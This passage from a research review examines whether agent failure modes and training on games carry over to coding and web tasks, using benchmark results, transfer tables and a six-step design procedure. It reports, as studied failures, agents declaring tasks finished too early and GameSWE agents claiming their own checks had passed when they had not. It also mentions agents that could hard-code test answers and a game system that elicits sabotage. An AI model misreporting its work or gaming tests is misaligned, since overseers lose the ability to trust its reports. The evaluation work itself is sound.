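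Two studies of transfer between coding benchmarks suggest another explanation: agents learn to check their work. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5-mini memories from five other coding benchmarks. The share of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it solved within three attempts rose from 73% to 77%. The paper attributes the benefit mainly to general routines, such as inspecting the code first and testing the result. Memories written as general insights helped more on average than full records, which lowered success on Terminal-Bench from 31.5% to 27.0%.

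In *DarwinX* (2026), a harness developed on Terminal-Bench solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 80.8% for a reference version. All seven skills it had gained were about checking work and meeting requirements for output files.

Neither study used games, so neither can show that a habit of checking carries over from a game to a repository. The explanation also fits Mirtaheri and colleagues' results poorly, because their agents often checked less when they had records to read.

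### From new tasks to new environments

A lesson that doesn't help with a new task in ALFWorld is unlikely to help in a code repository. A new task changes the goal and the location of objects, while a new environment usually also changes the available actions, the feedback and the definition of success. Lessons that depend on room names or a particular sequence of steps probably won't help in either case. The results from BenchTrace and from Zhao and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that most written lessons from game failures will help software agents.

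This inference is about probability, though, and may not always hold, because a lesson helps only if the agent doesn't already do what it recommends. For example, a lesson about finishing before the step limit would have no effect in a game where the agent always finishes in time, but it could help a great deal in a repository where half of the agent's attempts run out of turns. Someone who tested the lesson only on new game tasks would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

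The SWE-bench result may be an exception of this kind, but the two studies also transferred different material. Zhao and colleagues' main tests used only lessons from failures, while Mirtaheri and colleagues used full records that included successes, and one version used only successes. Zhao and colleagues' own comparison gives reason to expect better results from successful runs. The SWE-bench gain is therefore evidence that experience can carry over from a simulated laboratory to software, but not evidence that lessons from failures can.

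The gain also doesn't show that the agent learned anything specific to ScienceWorld, since records from every source had a similar effect. To test whether the useful steps in the ScienceWorld records caused the gain, researchers could give the agent equally long records with those steps removed. If SWE-bench success rose just as much, the benefit would have come from something else, such as the records' format or length.

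## Checking whether game scores and game training predict other performance

Storing lessons in memory doesn't change a model's weights, but developers can also train the weights on games or use game scores to choose a model for other work. Both would be cheap if they worked, because developers can run a game thousands of times and score it automatically.

### How models can rank alike and fail differently

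Researchers often compare two benchmarks with Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. ρ is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. In the invented example below, four models each attempt 100 game levels and 100 repository tasks, and every failure is due to either a loop or a false premise.

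| Model | Game score | Game failures: loop / false premise | Repository score | Repository failures: loop / false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 15 / 5 | 60 | 2 / 38 |
| B | 60 | 32 / 8 | 45 | 4 / 51 |
| C | 40 | 50 / 10 | 30 | 5 / 65 |
| D | 20 | 70 / 10 | 10 | 6 / 84 |

The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, so ρ is 1. But loops cause 167 of the 200 game failures and only 17 of the 255 repository failures. Preventing every loop could raise model D's game score from 20 to at most 90, and its repository score from 10 to at most 16.

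The rankings could match simply because some models are better at most things, even if the most useful repair differs between the two environments.

### Rank correlations across eight models

*LMGAME-BENCH* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on six video games: Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Candy Crush, Ace Attorney (a courtroom drama), Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and 2048 (merging numbered tiles). It then compared eight models' rankings on the games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks, leaving out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

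Sokoban rankings correlated strongly with performance in mathematics and coding, while Tetris and 2048 rankings were closest to those on pattern recognition tests. In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted game rankings from five abilities and concluded that mathematics and coding mattered most for all three games. The evidence for 2048 is weak because its predicted rankings had a correlation of only 0.25 with the real ones, and coding had no weight in the prediction. The correlations for Sokoban (0.93) and Tetris (0.83) are much higher, but a formula with five weights and an offset can fit a handful of models well by chance.

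Eight models are also too few for a reliable rank correlation. If two benchmarks rank the models identically, moving one model from last place to first on one of them drops ρ from 1 to 0.33. Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations, so a few would probably look strong even if games and benchmarks were unrelated.

Three of the eight models in the Sokoban ranking (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) tied at zero, even with a harness that gave them the board as a list of coordinates and kept a memory of earlier moves. The other five were all reasoning models, and they scored above zero. The correlation may therefore show little more than that reasoning models are better than other models at Sokoban, mathematics and coding.

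The coding tests were also very different from repository work. They included BigCodeBench, in which models write short Python programs using existing libraries, and Aider, in which they edit small programming exercises. Neither requires an agent to find a bug in a large codebase. A model's Sokoban rank might still predict how well it repairs software, but these correlations don't show whether it does.

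### What training on Sokoban and Tetris improves

Hu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on games. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its weights change to make rewarded behavior more likely. They trained the model on either a small Sokoban board or a simplified Tetris with two kinds of block, then tested it on other tasks, including block-stacking puzzles (Blocksworld), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and writing database queries (BIRD).

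| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Sokoban scores correlated with mathematics and coding scores across models, but training on Sokoban left the mathematics score almost unchanged and lowered the database score by 7.5 points. Such a correlation doesn't show that training a model on one task makes it better at the other.

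The model improved on the 2D version of Blocksworld but not on the text version. If it had become a better planner in general, it should have improved on both. It may instead have learned to read positions on a grid.

WebShop has no grid, so its gain needs another explanation. Training and testing used the same prompt format, and a weak model might score higher just by learning to act correctly within it. Better planning could also have contributed, but the researchers didn't separate the two effects. They also didn't test either trained model on repairing a repository.

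### Training in one environment and testing in four others

The most complete table of training transfer comes from Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in one environment at a time and tested each trained model in all five: WebShop, ALFWorld, the grid world BabyAI, the crafting game TextCraft, and SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search tool. These are the scores for the 7B model, averaged over eight attempts per task:

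| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

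Bold marks the environment in which the model trained. In that environment, training raised scores by an average of 41 points for the 7B model and 51 for the 3B model. In the other environments, the average gains were 3.4 and 3.3 points, respectively. Across both sizes, 12 of the 40 scores in the other environments were lower than the untrained model's.

The largest drop was in WebShop, where BabyAI training cut the 7B model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on this list and then struggled to produce valid actions without it. This can't fully explain the drop, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

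The 7B model's largest gain in a new environment was also in WebShop, after training on SearchQA. The untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got many irrelevant products. The SearchQA-trained model searched for the key details and chose the right product. Both environments require writing good search queries, a skill that none of the three games teaches.

Training in WebShop or SearchQA lowered the 7B model's score in ALFWorld. The researchers attribute this to ALFWorld's strict commands and its uninformative "Nothing happens" message.

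Developers don't have to rely on transfer, however, if they can train in both environments. After WebShop training, training in TextCraft raised the 7B model's TextCraft score to 82.5 and left its WebShop score almost unchanged at 86.3. But a second round of training can also lower the model's score in an environment it hasn't trained in. TextCraft training had raised the model's WebShop score to 38.3, and adding BabyAI training reduced it to 23.0.

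### How training changes the mix of errors

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failed runs into eight error types:

- **Instruction misinterpretation:** the agent misunderstands the request or answers in the wrong format.
- **Guessing or fabrication:** it makes something up instead of using its tools to find out.
- **Action execution failure:** it produces an action the environment can't carry out.
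- **Constraint prioritization failure:** it gives up an essential requirement to satisfy a minor one.
- **Confirmation bias:** it becomes confident that it is right and stops checking.
- **State or memory inconsistency:** it forgets recent results or repeats completed steps.
- **Logic or numerical deficit:** it reasons or calculates incorrectly.
- **Termination protocol failure:** it stops too early or doesn't give the command that ends the task.

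Confirmation bias made up more than 10% of errors in every environment, whether or not the agent had trained there. Guessing was about equally common in SearchQA for agents trained there (23.8%) and agents trained elsewhere (21.2%). But in WebShop, state or memory inconsistency accounted for 4.3% of errors among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere.

Training can therefore change the mix of failures even when the environment stays the same. Someone who compares a model's failures in ALFWorld and WebShop could mistake a training effect for an environment effect if the model was trained in only one of them. Most developers don't publish enough about their training data to rule this out.

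In one of the study's SearchQA cases, an agent trained on the game ALFWorld kept sending nearly identical searches and getting the same results, while an agent trained on SearchQA made its query more specific and recovered. One case isn't enough to show that ALFWorld training caused the loop. A detector that flags only identical commands would miss this loop, as it would miss the file-reading loops in SWE-Bench Pro.

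### Scoring each move with a game solver

In most of this training, the model learns only whether it won or lost. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, made use of something a game can provide and a repository usually can't: a solver that calculates how far the player is from winning. They trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, Minesweeper or Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving blocked cars, and gave it credit for each move:

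credit = *N*(state before the move) − *N*(state after the move)

*N* is the smallest number of moves needed to win. Suppose a Sokoban player is 12 moves from winning. A good push leaves 11 moves and gets a credit of +1, while a step in the wrong direction leaves 13 and gets −1. Pushing a box into a corner where it is stuck makes the puzzle unsolvable, and the method gives that push a credit of −12.

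A few penalties of that size could dominate the training, so the researchers compress the credits with a function that barely changes small values but shrinks large ones. After compression, the −12 penalty counts about 3.6 times as much as a −1, instead of 12 times. They then rescale the result and add a small amount of it to the usual reward for winning.

The table compares CAST with four other training methods. GRPO, GSPO and DAPO use only the final result, while GiGPO also gives credit for individual steps by comparing different attempts. The scores are success rates, averaged over the three training games.

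| Training method | Training games | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 30.2% | 18.8% |
| GRPO | 44.9% | 27.2% | 17.5% |
| GSPO | 41.9% | 32.1% | 17.3% |
| DAPO | 44.7% | 30.4% | 16.6% |
| GiGPO | 45.4% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| CAST | 62.1% | 37.9% | 22.7% |

The four other methods more than doubled the success rate in the training games, but barely changed it in ALFWorld and slightly lowered it in WebShop. CAST raised the success rate by 7.7 percentage points in ALFWorld and 3.9 points in WebShop, and models trained with it did better than the untrained model whichever game they were trained on.

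The comparison with DAPO is especially informative because CAST is DAPO with only the solver's credits added. A model that learns which moves helped may pick up more general habits than one that learns only whether it won. Wang and colleagues didn't analyze which failures became rarer in ALFWorld or WebShop, so the result doesn't show that the model stopped making mistakes it had also made in the games.

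The same method would be hard to use for software, where no solver can calculate how many edits separate a half-finished patch from a correct one. The number of passing tests is a poor substitute, since agents can hard-code the answers. But an estimate might be enough, since in Rush Hour a neural network that learned to estimate the value of each position worked almost as well as the exact solver.

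### From web pages to games and code

Transfer could also run from the web to games. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recorded web interactions to predict what page appears after an action. Such a world model can simulate websites, so agents can practice without making real purchases or overloading real sites.

To test whether this knowledge was useful elsewhere, they trained the model further on a small number of examples from four other kinds of environment. They gave an ordinary Qwen3 model the same examples. GPT-4o then rated each prediction's accuracy and realism, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

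| Environment | Qwen3, 1,500 examples | WebWorld, 1,500 examples | Qwen3, 3,000 examples | WebWorld, 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.253 | 0.473 | 0.374 | 0.522 |
| Code | 0.147 | 0.396 | 0.196 | 0.471 |
| Desktop programs | 0.322 | 0.705 | 0.511 | 0.719 |
| Online services (APIs) | 0.088 | 0.299 | 0.258 | 0.292 |

Web training helped in all four, but it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from knowledge of the web. Some may have come from practice at predicting the result of an action, which WebWorld had already done a million times, while Qwen3 had to learn the task from the new examples. If practice explains WebWorld's lead, the lead should shrink as Qwen3 trains on more examples. It nearly disappeared for online services once Qwen3 had 3,000 examples, but it grew slightly for code.

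Predicting what an action will do is also different from choosing a good one, as the gap between quiz answers and task success in TextWorld showed. When Xiao and colleagues trained agents on WebWorld's simulated pages, Qwen3-8B's success rate on WebArena rose from 9.8% to 20.7%. But they measured agent success only on web tasks, so the gains in games and code were only in prediction.

### Game scores in late 2026

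The studies above used small or older models. In at least some harnesses, the newest models score at or near 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model, gives 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores on the foundation's standard harness are lower. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% for Fable 5.2, and another Mowshowitz article, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes an ARC Prize figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

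Two other benchmarks are closer to paid work. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports Fable 5.2's scores on both and a Remote Labor Index score for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

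| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | 70.3% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, score in ARC Prize's list | 99.95% | 100% | 97.72% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | 49.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | – | – | 41.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score. In ARC Prize's list, GPT-6 Astra leads by only about two percentage points, and on the standard harness Fable 5.2 is ahead. Whether the game ranks these two models in the same order as the freelance work therefore depends on the harness. Even with a single harness, two models can't establish a correlation, because ρ can only be 1 or −1 unless they tie.

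### What the harness changes

The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between requests. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Switching to the adapted harness raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same weights and games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for promoting the higher score.

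OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also notes that commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model, whereas ARC Prize chose a generic one to make comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see. Both harnesses are reasonable, but a company that plans to use a model with its provider's own memory features would learn more from the adapted score.

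Astra could solve nearly all of the games once it kept its earlier reasoning, so many of its failures on the standard harness were not due to an inability to work out the rules. A researcher who had studied only the standard runs might have concluded that Astra was poor at learning unfamiliar worlds, and expected it to be equally poor at learning an unfamiliar codebase. That prediction could easily be wrong if the agent kept its reasoning between steps while working on the code.

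The harness also affects how much other settings seem to matter. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. On the adapted harness, they ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9% across all settings.

### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 and 49.1% on FrontierCode, but these scores can't be directly compared to show how much its game and coding abilities differ. ARC-AGI-3 takes into account how many actions a model needs compared with people, while FrontierCode measures whether a maintainer would accept a change. Scores also depend on how difficult the designers make the tasks. If an agent solves 49 of 100 coding tasks and the designers add 100 easy ones that it always solves, its score rises to 74.5% without any change in its ability.

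Even scores on the same benchmark can differ too much between studies to compare. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.0 on WebShop in Hu and colleagues' study and 28.6 in Xi and colleagues', which used different prompts and a different test setup. The gap between these scores is larger than most of the training gains in either study.

Very high and very low scores also give little information about failures. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, so ARC Prize had to read replays to find out what each was getting wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which leaves no failed games to study in that harness, but doesn't mean that failures have disappeared elsewhere. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks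 from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

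## Designing benchmarks whose failure findings can be generalized

Designers can rule out many other explanations for a difference between environments if they plan the comparison before they collect any runs.

### A procedure in six steps

1. **State the claim.** Write down whether labels, frequencies, a detector or a repair should carry over, and what result would count against the claim. A common mistake is to test one kind of transfer and report another. It shows when researchers find loops in both a game and a repository and conclude that a loop detector built for the game will work in both.
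2. **Choose the source and target tasks.** The failure must be possible in both environments, and the tasks should otherwise be as similar as the designers can make them. Many designers simply take the tasks that are available. The sign of this is a failure mode that never appears in one environment because the agent had no way to commit it. For example, an agent that picks from a list of valid commands can't name a missing object.
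3. **Hold the model, harness and budget fixed.** If only the environment is supposed to differ, a change of harness or step limit can produce a false result. To check, run a second harness in one environment. If the failure mix changes as much between harnesses as it did between environments, the original comparison shows little about the environment.
4. **Label the runs without revealing the hypothesis.** Annotators will see whether a run comes from a game, but they don't need to know which environment should have more loops, which model they are reading or whether the run succeeded. The usual mistake is to have one team label the games and another label the repositories. It shows when the teams exchange some runs and disagree about them, even though each team was consistent on its own.
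5. **Compare the proportions.** Researchers often treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that two rates are similar. The confidence interval exposes this mistake. An interval from −15 to +20 percentage points is compatible with equal rates and also with a large gap.
6. **Test the detector and the repair on an environment kept aside.** Fix the detector's threshold and the wording of the repair before looking at any results from that environment. If the detector needs 10 to 15 labeled runs to adapt, take them from a separate set. Designers who keep adjusting a repair on the test tasks will see its benefit shrink on new ones.

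Fixes designed around observed failures can help less on new tasks. *Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) studied agents in five simulated workplaces and changed the tools to prevent the failures it found. Success rates rose by an average of 11.8% on the tasks it had analyzed and 7.0% on held-out tasks. Both sets came from the same five workplaces, so a new environment would be a harder test.

### Changing one feature of a website at a time

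BreakingWeb, the benchmark in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, has 519 tasks on seven simulated websites. The agent attempts each task twice, once on the ordinary site and once on a version with one planned change. The instruction and the definition of success stay the same, so a difference between the two attempts is good evidence of the change's effect.

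In one shopping task, for example, the agent has to return an item, but the altered site's server reports success without recording the return. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the report and declared the task finished at step 5. It could have found the problem by checking the order's status.

An alteration can affect the site's content, its stored data, the network or the page in the browser. The researchers allowed only alterations that were repeatable, realistic, visible to the agent and possible to work around. When people attempted 140 of the tasks, their first-attempt pass rate fell from 76.4% on the ordinary sites to 66.4% on the altered ones. The six main agents lost an average of 22.9 percentage points across all the tasks, so the alterations were much harder for them than for people.

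The table shows why a benchmark should report failures separately for each site. It covers failed runs by the six agents on the altered sites and leaves out runs that the researchers couldn't classify with their rules.

| Site modeled on | Classified failures | Agent declared the task finished too early | Repeated one action | Made the required changes but also altered something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
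| Amazon | 237 | 84.8% | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| Booking | 229 | 77.3% | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Gmail | 312 | 83.6% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| A learning platform | 190 | 80.0% | 3.2% | 16.8% |
| A patient portal | 226 | 89.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Reddit | 404 | 69.5% | 4.7% | 25.7% |
| Robinhood | 243 | 43.6% | 16.5% | 39.9% |

Repetition caused about 7% of failures overall, but its share was more than five times as high on the Robinhood site as on the Amazon site. To find out how much of this gap comes from the sites themselves, designers would need to apply the same alterations to similar tasks on every site.

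The repetition column also undercounts loops. A run counted only if it had at least five identical actions in a row, and the rules first checked whether the agent had declared the task finished. An agent that clicked a broken button ten times and then reported success would therefore appear in the "too early" column. Allowing several labels per run would avoid this problem.

The harness mattered even more than the site. The six agents read each page as text, but the researchers also ran three of the models in a harness that showed only screenshots. With screenshots, the share of failures in which the agent got stuck, nearly always by repeating an action, rose from 3% to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2% to 33% for GPT-5.4 and from 25% to 63% for Claude Opus 4.7. Someone comparing a text game with websites seen through screenshots could easily mistake this increase for an effect of the web.

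### Telling agent errors from impossible tasks

Designers can also test how agents respond when tools change, but removing a tool may make a task impossible, in which case a failed run shows nothing about the agent's ability.

ProEvolve, the system in *The World Won't Stay Still*, represents an environment as a graph. The points are pieces of data, such as a customer or an order, and the links are tools that lead from one piece to another. The system can add a capability, create a shortcut between two pieces of data, or remove a tool. It then updates everything that depends on the change, and each new version builds on the one before. ProEvolve created 200 versions of an online shop with 3,000 tasks, and 20 versions of an airline booking system with 300 tasks.

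Each task uses only data and tools that exist in its version, and a reference run records one way to complete it. Suppose an agent has to find out what a customer bought, but the tool that lists purchases is missing. If the agent can still look up the customer's orders and then the products in each order, the task is possible and a failure is probably the agent's fault. If the order tool is missing too, the agent should say that the task can't be done.

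Scoring has to credit agents that succeed by a longer route. ProEvolve does this by checking whether the agent obtained the necessary facts, regardless of which tools it used. A benchmark that required one particular sequence of tool calls would mark these agents as failing.

A faulty check can also make a possible task look impossible. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for this in a benchmark where agents edit games in Roblox Studio, the software for building Roblox games. They ran a human-written solution to each task to confirm that the checks would accept a correct answer. They also ran the checks on the unedited game to find tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

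Turkel and colleagues dropped four of the 117 tasks. In one of them, the agent was supposed to fix a price written directly into the code, but the setup had never put it there. An agent could still pass five of the remaining 113 tasks by doing nothing. The researchers kept these five because such tasks show whether an agent breaks something that already works, but they would be poor for studying how agents fail to make a change.

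### Changing the environment to see which failures disappear

Song and colleagues looked for the causes of failures by changing the environment. Their five workplaces were an airline, a shop, a file system, a customer database and a medical records system. In 142 failed runs, they marked the first subtask the agent got wrong. They then changed what the tools returned, without changing the model or its instructions.

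In the medical system, for example, a tool returned only some of a patient's records by default, and agents often didn't realize there were more. The improved tool reported how many records existed and how many it had returned. The table shows GPT-4.1's failures on the 30 tasks the researchers had analyzed in each of two workplaces.

| First failure in the run | Medical, before | Medical, after | Shop, before | Shop, after |
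|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not find the necessary information | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Made a mistake in using a tool's output | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Broke a rule of the workplace | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **5** | **11** | **5** |

The change removed all ten search failures in the medical system, but total failures fell by only six. Agents now retrieved more records, and four runs reached the token limit. The first failure in a run can hide others that would have come later, so fixing one type of failure may save fewer runs than the number in which it occurred.

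A failure can also disappear because the tool now does the difficult step. In the shop, the improved tools returned products sorted by price, so the agent no longer had to do it. Song and colleagues therefore also tested some failed steps separately. When given only a list of times, the model could reliably calculate the average it had got wrong during the full task. They concluded that the other text in its context had distracted it.

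The same method could test whether a failure has the same cause in two environments. If clearer error messages reduced repeated actions in both a game and a repository, that would be better evidence of a shared cause than being able to give both failures the same label.

### Coding agents inside running games

Some benchmarks combine real programming with the exact checks that a game allows. In *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents write or repair mods, which are add-ons that change how a game works. The 150 tasks cover 12 games, including Minecraft and Stardew Valley. The agent can't open the game while working on a task. Afterward, a program loads the code into the real game, performs actions such as saving or restarting, and checks the resulting state.

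The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 69.0% of the tasks, averaged over the games. Across all seven models, 617 of 1,050 attempts failed:

| Where the attempt failed | All seven models | GPT-6 Astra | GLM 5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent left the code unchanged | 99 | 0 | 70 |
| Before any test could run | 113 | 10 | 11 |
| In a test of the requested change | 389 | 45 | 34 |
| After passing those tests | 16 | 2 | 1 |

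One model accounts for 70 of the 99 attempts that left the code unchanged, so the combined figures describe no single model well. Where agents did change the code, Shen and colleagues found that failures clustered where the code met the game:

- **Wrong assumptions about the game's interfaces.** In Balatro, a card game, an agent's code added new cards only if a certain object was a function. The object behaved like a function but had a different type, so the cards never appeared.
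- **Broken packaging rules.** Some mods for Garry's Mod contained files that the required layout didn't allow.
- **Missed events.** A repair for Don't Starve Together passed 18 of 19 tests. It failed when a player had saved a statue before switching on the option that made it repairable.

In at least 191 of the failed attempts, the agent reported in its final message that its own checks had passed. These agents had no way to test their code in the game, so the result doesn't show how many errors they would have fixed with feedback from the game. The lack of in-game testing also makes the benchmark a poor match for a text game, where the agent sees a reply after every command.

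Although Shen and colleagues tried to make the tasks equally difficult across games, Opus 5.5 solved only 40% of the tasks for Palworld, a survival game, compared with 90% for Balatro. But all ten Palworld tasks require creating a new mod, while all ten Balatro tasks are repairs, which were easier for every model. To compare the games fairly, the benchmark would need both kinds of task for each game.

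In OpenGameEval, the agent can inspect and edit the game world as it works. The checks examine the edited world, a simulated play session or both. Turkel and colleagues gave 13 models 16 attempts at each of 84 main tasks, and the best model succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts. Every model failed all 16 attempts at six of the tasks, all of which involve something that happens during play, such as health that recovers two seconds after damage or a warning when a driver goes the wrong way.

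Several of the tasks that best separated strong models from weak ones had implicit requirements. In one, the player had to bounce after shooting the ground nearby. The implicit requirement was that shooting a wall must not cause a bounce, and only 19% of attempts passed.

The benchmark also separates tools for inspecting objects from tools for acting on them, so researchers can measure one possible cause of failure, acting without inspecting first. Turkel and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task. On tasks that only required changes to objects in the game world, runs that inspected every relevant object before acting on it succeeded 13.4 percentage points more often than runs that inspected none. The difference was 9.8 points on tasks that only required writing code. Better runs may have differed in other ways too, so a designer would still need to make agents inspect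 objects first and see whether success rose.

Neither benchmark shows whether mistakes made while playing a game carry over to software engineering, because the agents program the games instead of playing them. The benchmarks could still serve as an intermediate test. If a failure detector developed on a text game fails even in OpenGameEval, where the state is easy to check, it is unlikely to work in an ordinary repository.

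### A worked example: repeating an ineffective action

Suppose a team wants to know whether the failure "repeats an ineffective action" carries over from a text game to repository repair. They expect to find it in both, but more often in the game because its messages give less information.

Counting identical commands would not work, because rerunning a test after an edit is not a repeat. The team instead applies the label when three conditions hold:

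- The agent makes the same attempt at least three times.
- It gets the same unhelpful result each time.
- Nothing that could affect the result has changed in between.

The threshold of three allows one retry in case the first result was a fluke. The attempts don't have to be consecutive, so an agent that looks around the room between attempts still gets the label.

| Situation | Text game | Repository | Does the label apply? |
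|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant has changed | Trying a locked cupboard three times | Running a failing test three times without an edit | Yes |
| Something relevant has changed | Trying the cupboard again after unlocking it | Running the test again after editing the code it covers | No |
| Only something irrelevant has changed | Picking up a mug between the attempts | Correcting a typo in the documentation between the runs | Yes |
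| The result depends on time | Checking a pot three times while the water heats | Checking three times whether a server has started | No |

A script can check the third condition from the game's recorded state. In the repository, a script can compare file versions, but a person may have to judge whether an edit could have affected the test. Two annotators try the definition on pilot runs, revise it, and then label new runs independently. The team calculates their agreement separately for each environment.

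The team runs one model in the same harness in both environments and allows three times as many steps as a reference solution needs. It picks tasks of similar difficulty, which the model solves about half the time in a trial. The annotators receive the runs in random order and don't see the prediction or the outcomes.

The team also has to decide how many failed runs it needs. Suppose it wants to be able to tell a 30% share from a 50% share. For each environment, the approximate number is

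*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists (80% power). With shares of 0.3 and 0.5, *n* = 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90 failed runs per environment. A model that fails half its attempts would need about 180 attempts in each environment.

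The 90 runs must be independent. If the team uses three failed runs from each task and their labels have a correlation of 0.5, it needs 180 runs from 60 tasks. Tasks from the same codebase can also be related. GameSWE's 150 tasks come from 60 groups of related code, so Shen and colleagues kept each group together when they calculated uncertainty. Turkel and colleagues tested for the same problem and found that success rates were no more similar among tasks set in the same game world than among other tasks.

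Labeling errors further raise the number of failed runs needed. If annotators miss 20% of real repeats and wrongly label 10% of the other runs as repeats, true shares of 30% and 50% would appear as 31% and 45%. The team would then need about 185 failed runs per environment.

Suppose the annotators agree well in both environments and find the failure in 45 of 90 failed game runs and 27 of 90 failed repository runs. The label applies in both environments, but the failure is 20 percentage points more common in the game, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34. To test whether poor feedback explains the gap, the team could add the reason for each failed command to the game's messages. If the game's share then fell toward 30%, poor feedback would probably account for much of the difference.

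Showing that two shares are similar takes more data. If both are really 40%, the team would need about 410 failed runs per environment to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 10 percentage points or more.

To test the detector, the team fixes a rule using the game runs, then applies it to runs from repositories the team has not yet examined, including successful runs. If a rule that compares only the commands does badly but one that also tracks edits does well, the underlying sign of failure may still carry over.

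The repair might be an instruction to inspect or change something before making a third attempt. The team gives the agent this instruction in a randomly chosen half of the new repository runs. It measures both repetition and overall success, because an agent could follow the instruction by running fewer tests and then submit worse patches. Detecting a rise in success from 40% to 50% would take about 385 runs in each group.

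### When to use games and when to use realistic tasks

Samples of this size are easier to collect in games, where runs are usually shorter and cheaper. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, one pass through BreakingWeb's 519 task pairs took 226 hours of running time. In a game, researchers can also restore an exact state, change one feature and rerun the same decision. They can control a task's length too, as HORIZON does.

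The main argument against testing agents in games is that the results may not apply elsewhere. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that alters multiplayer games to elicit behaviors such as betrayal and sabotage, and acknowledges that conclusions from games may generalize poorly to real-world settings.

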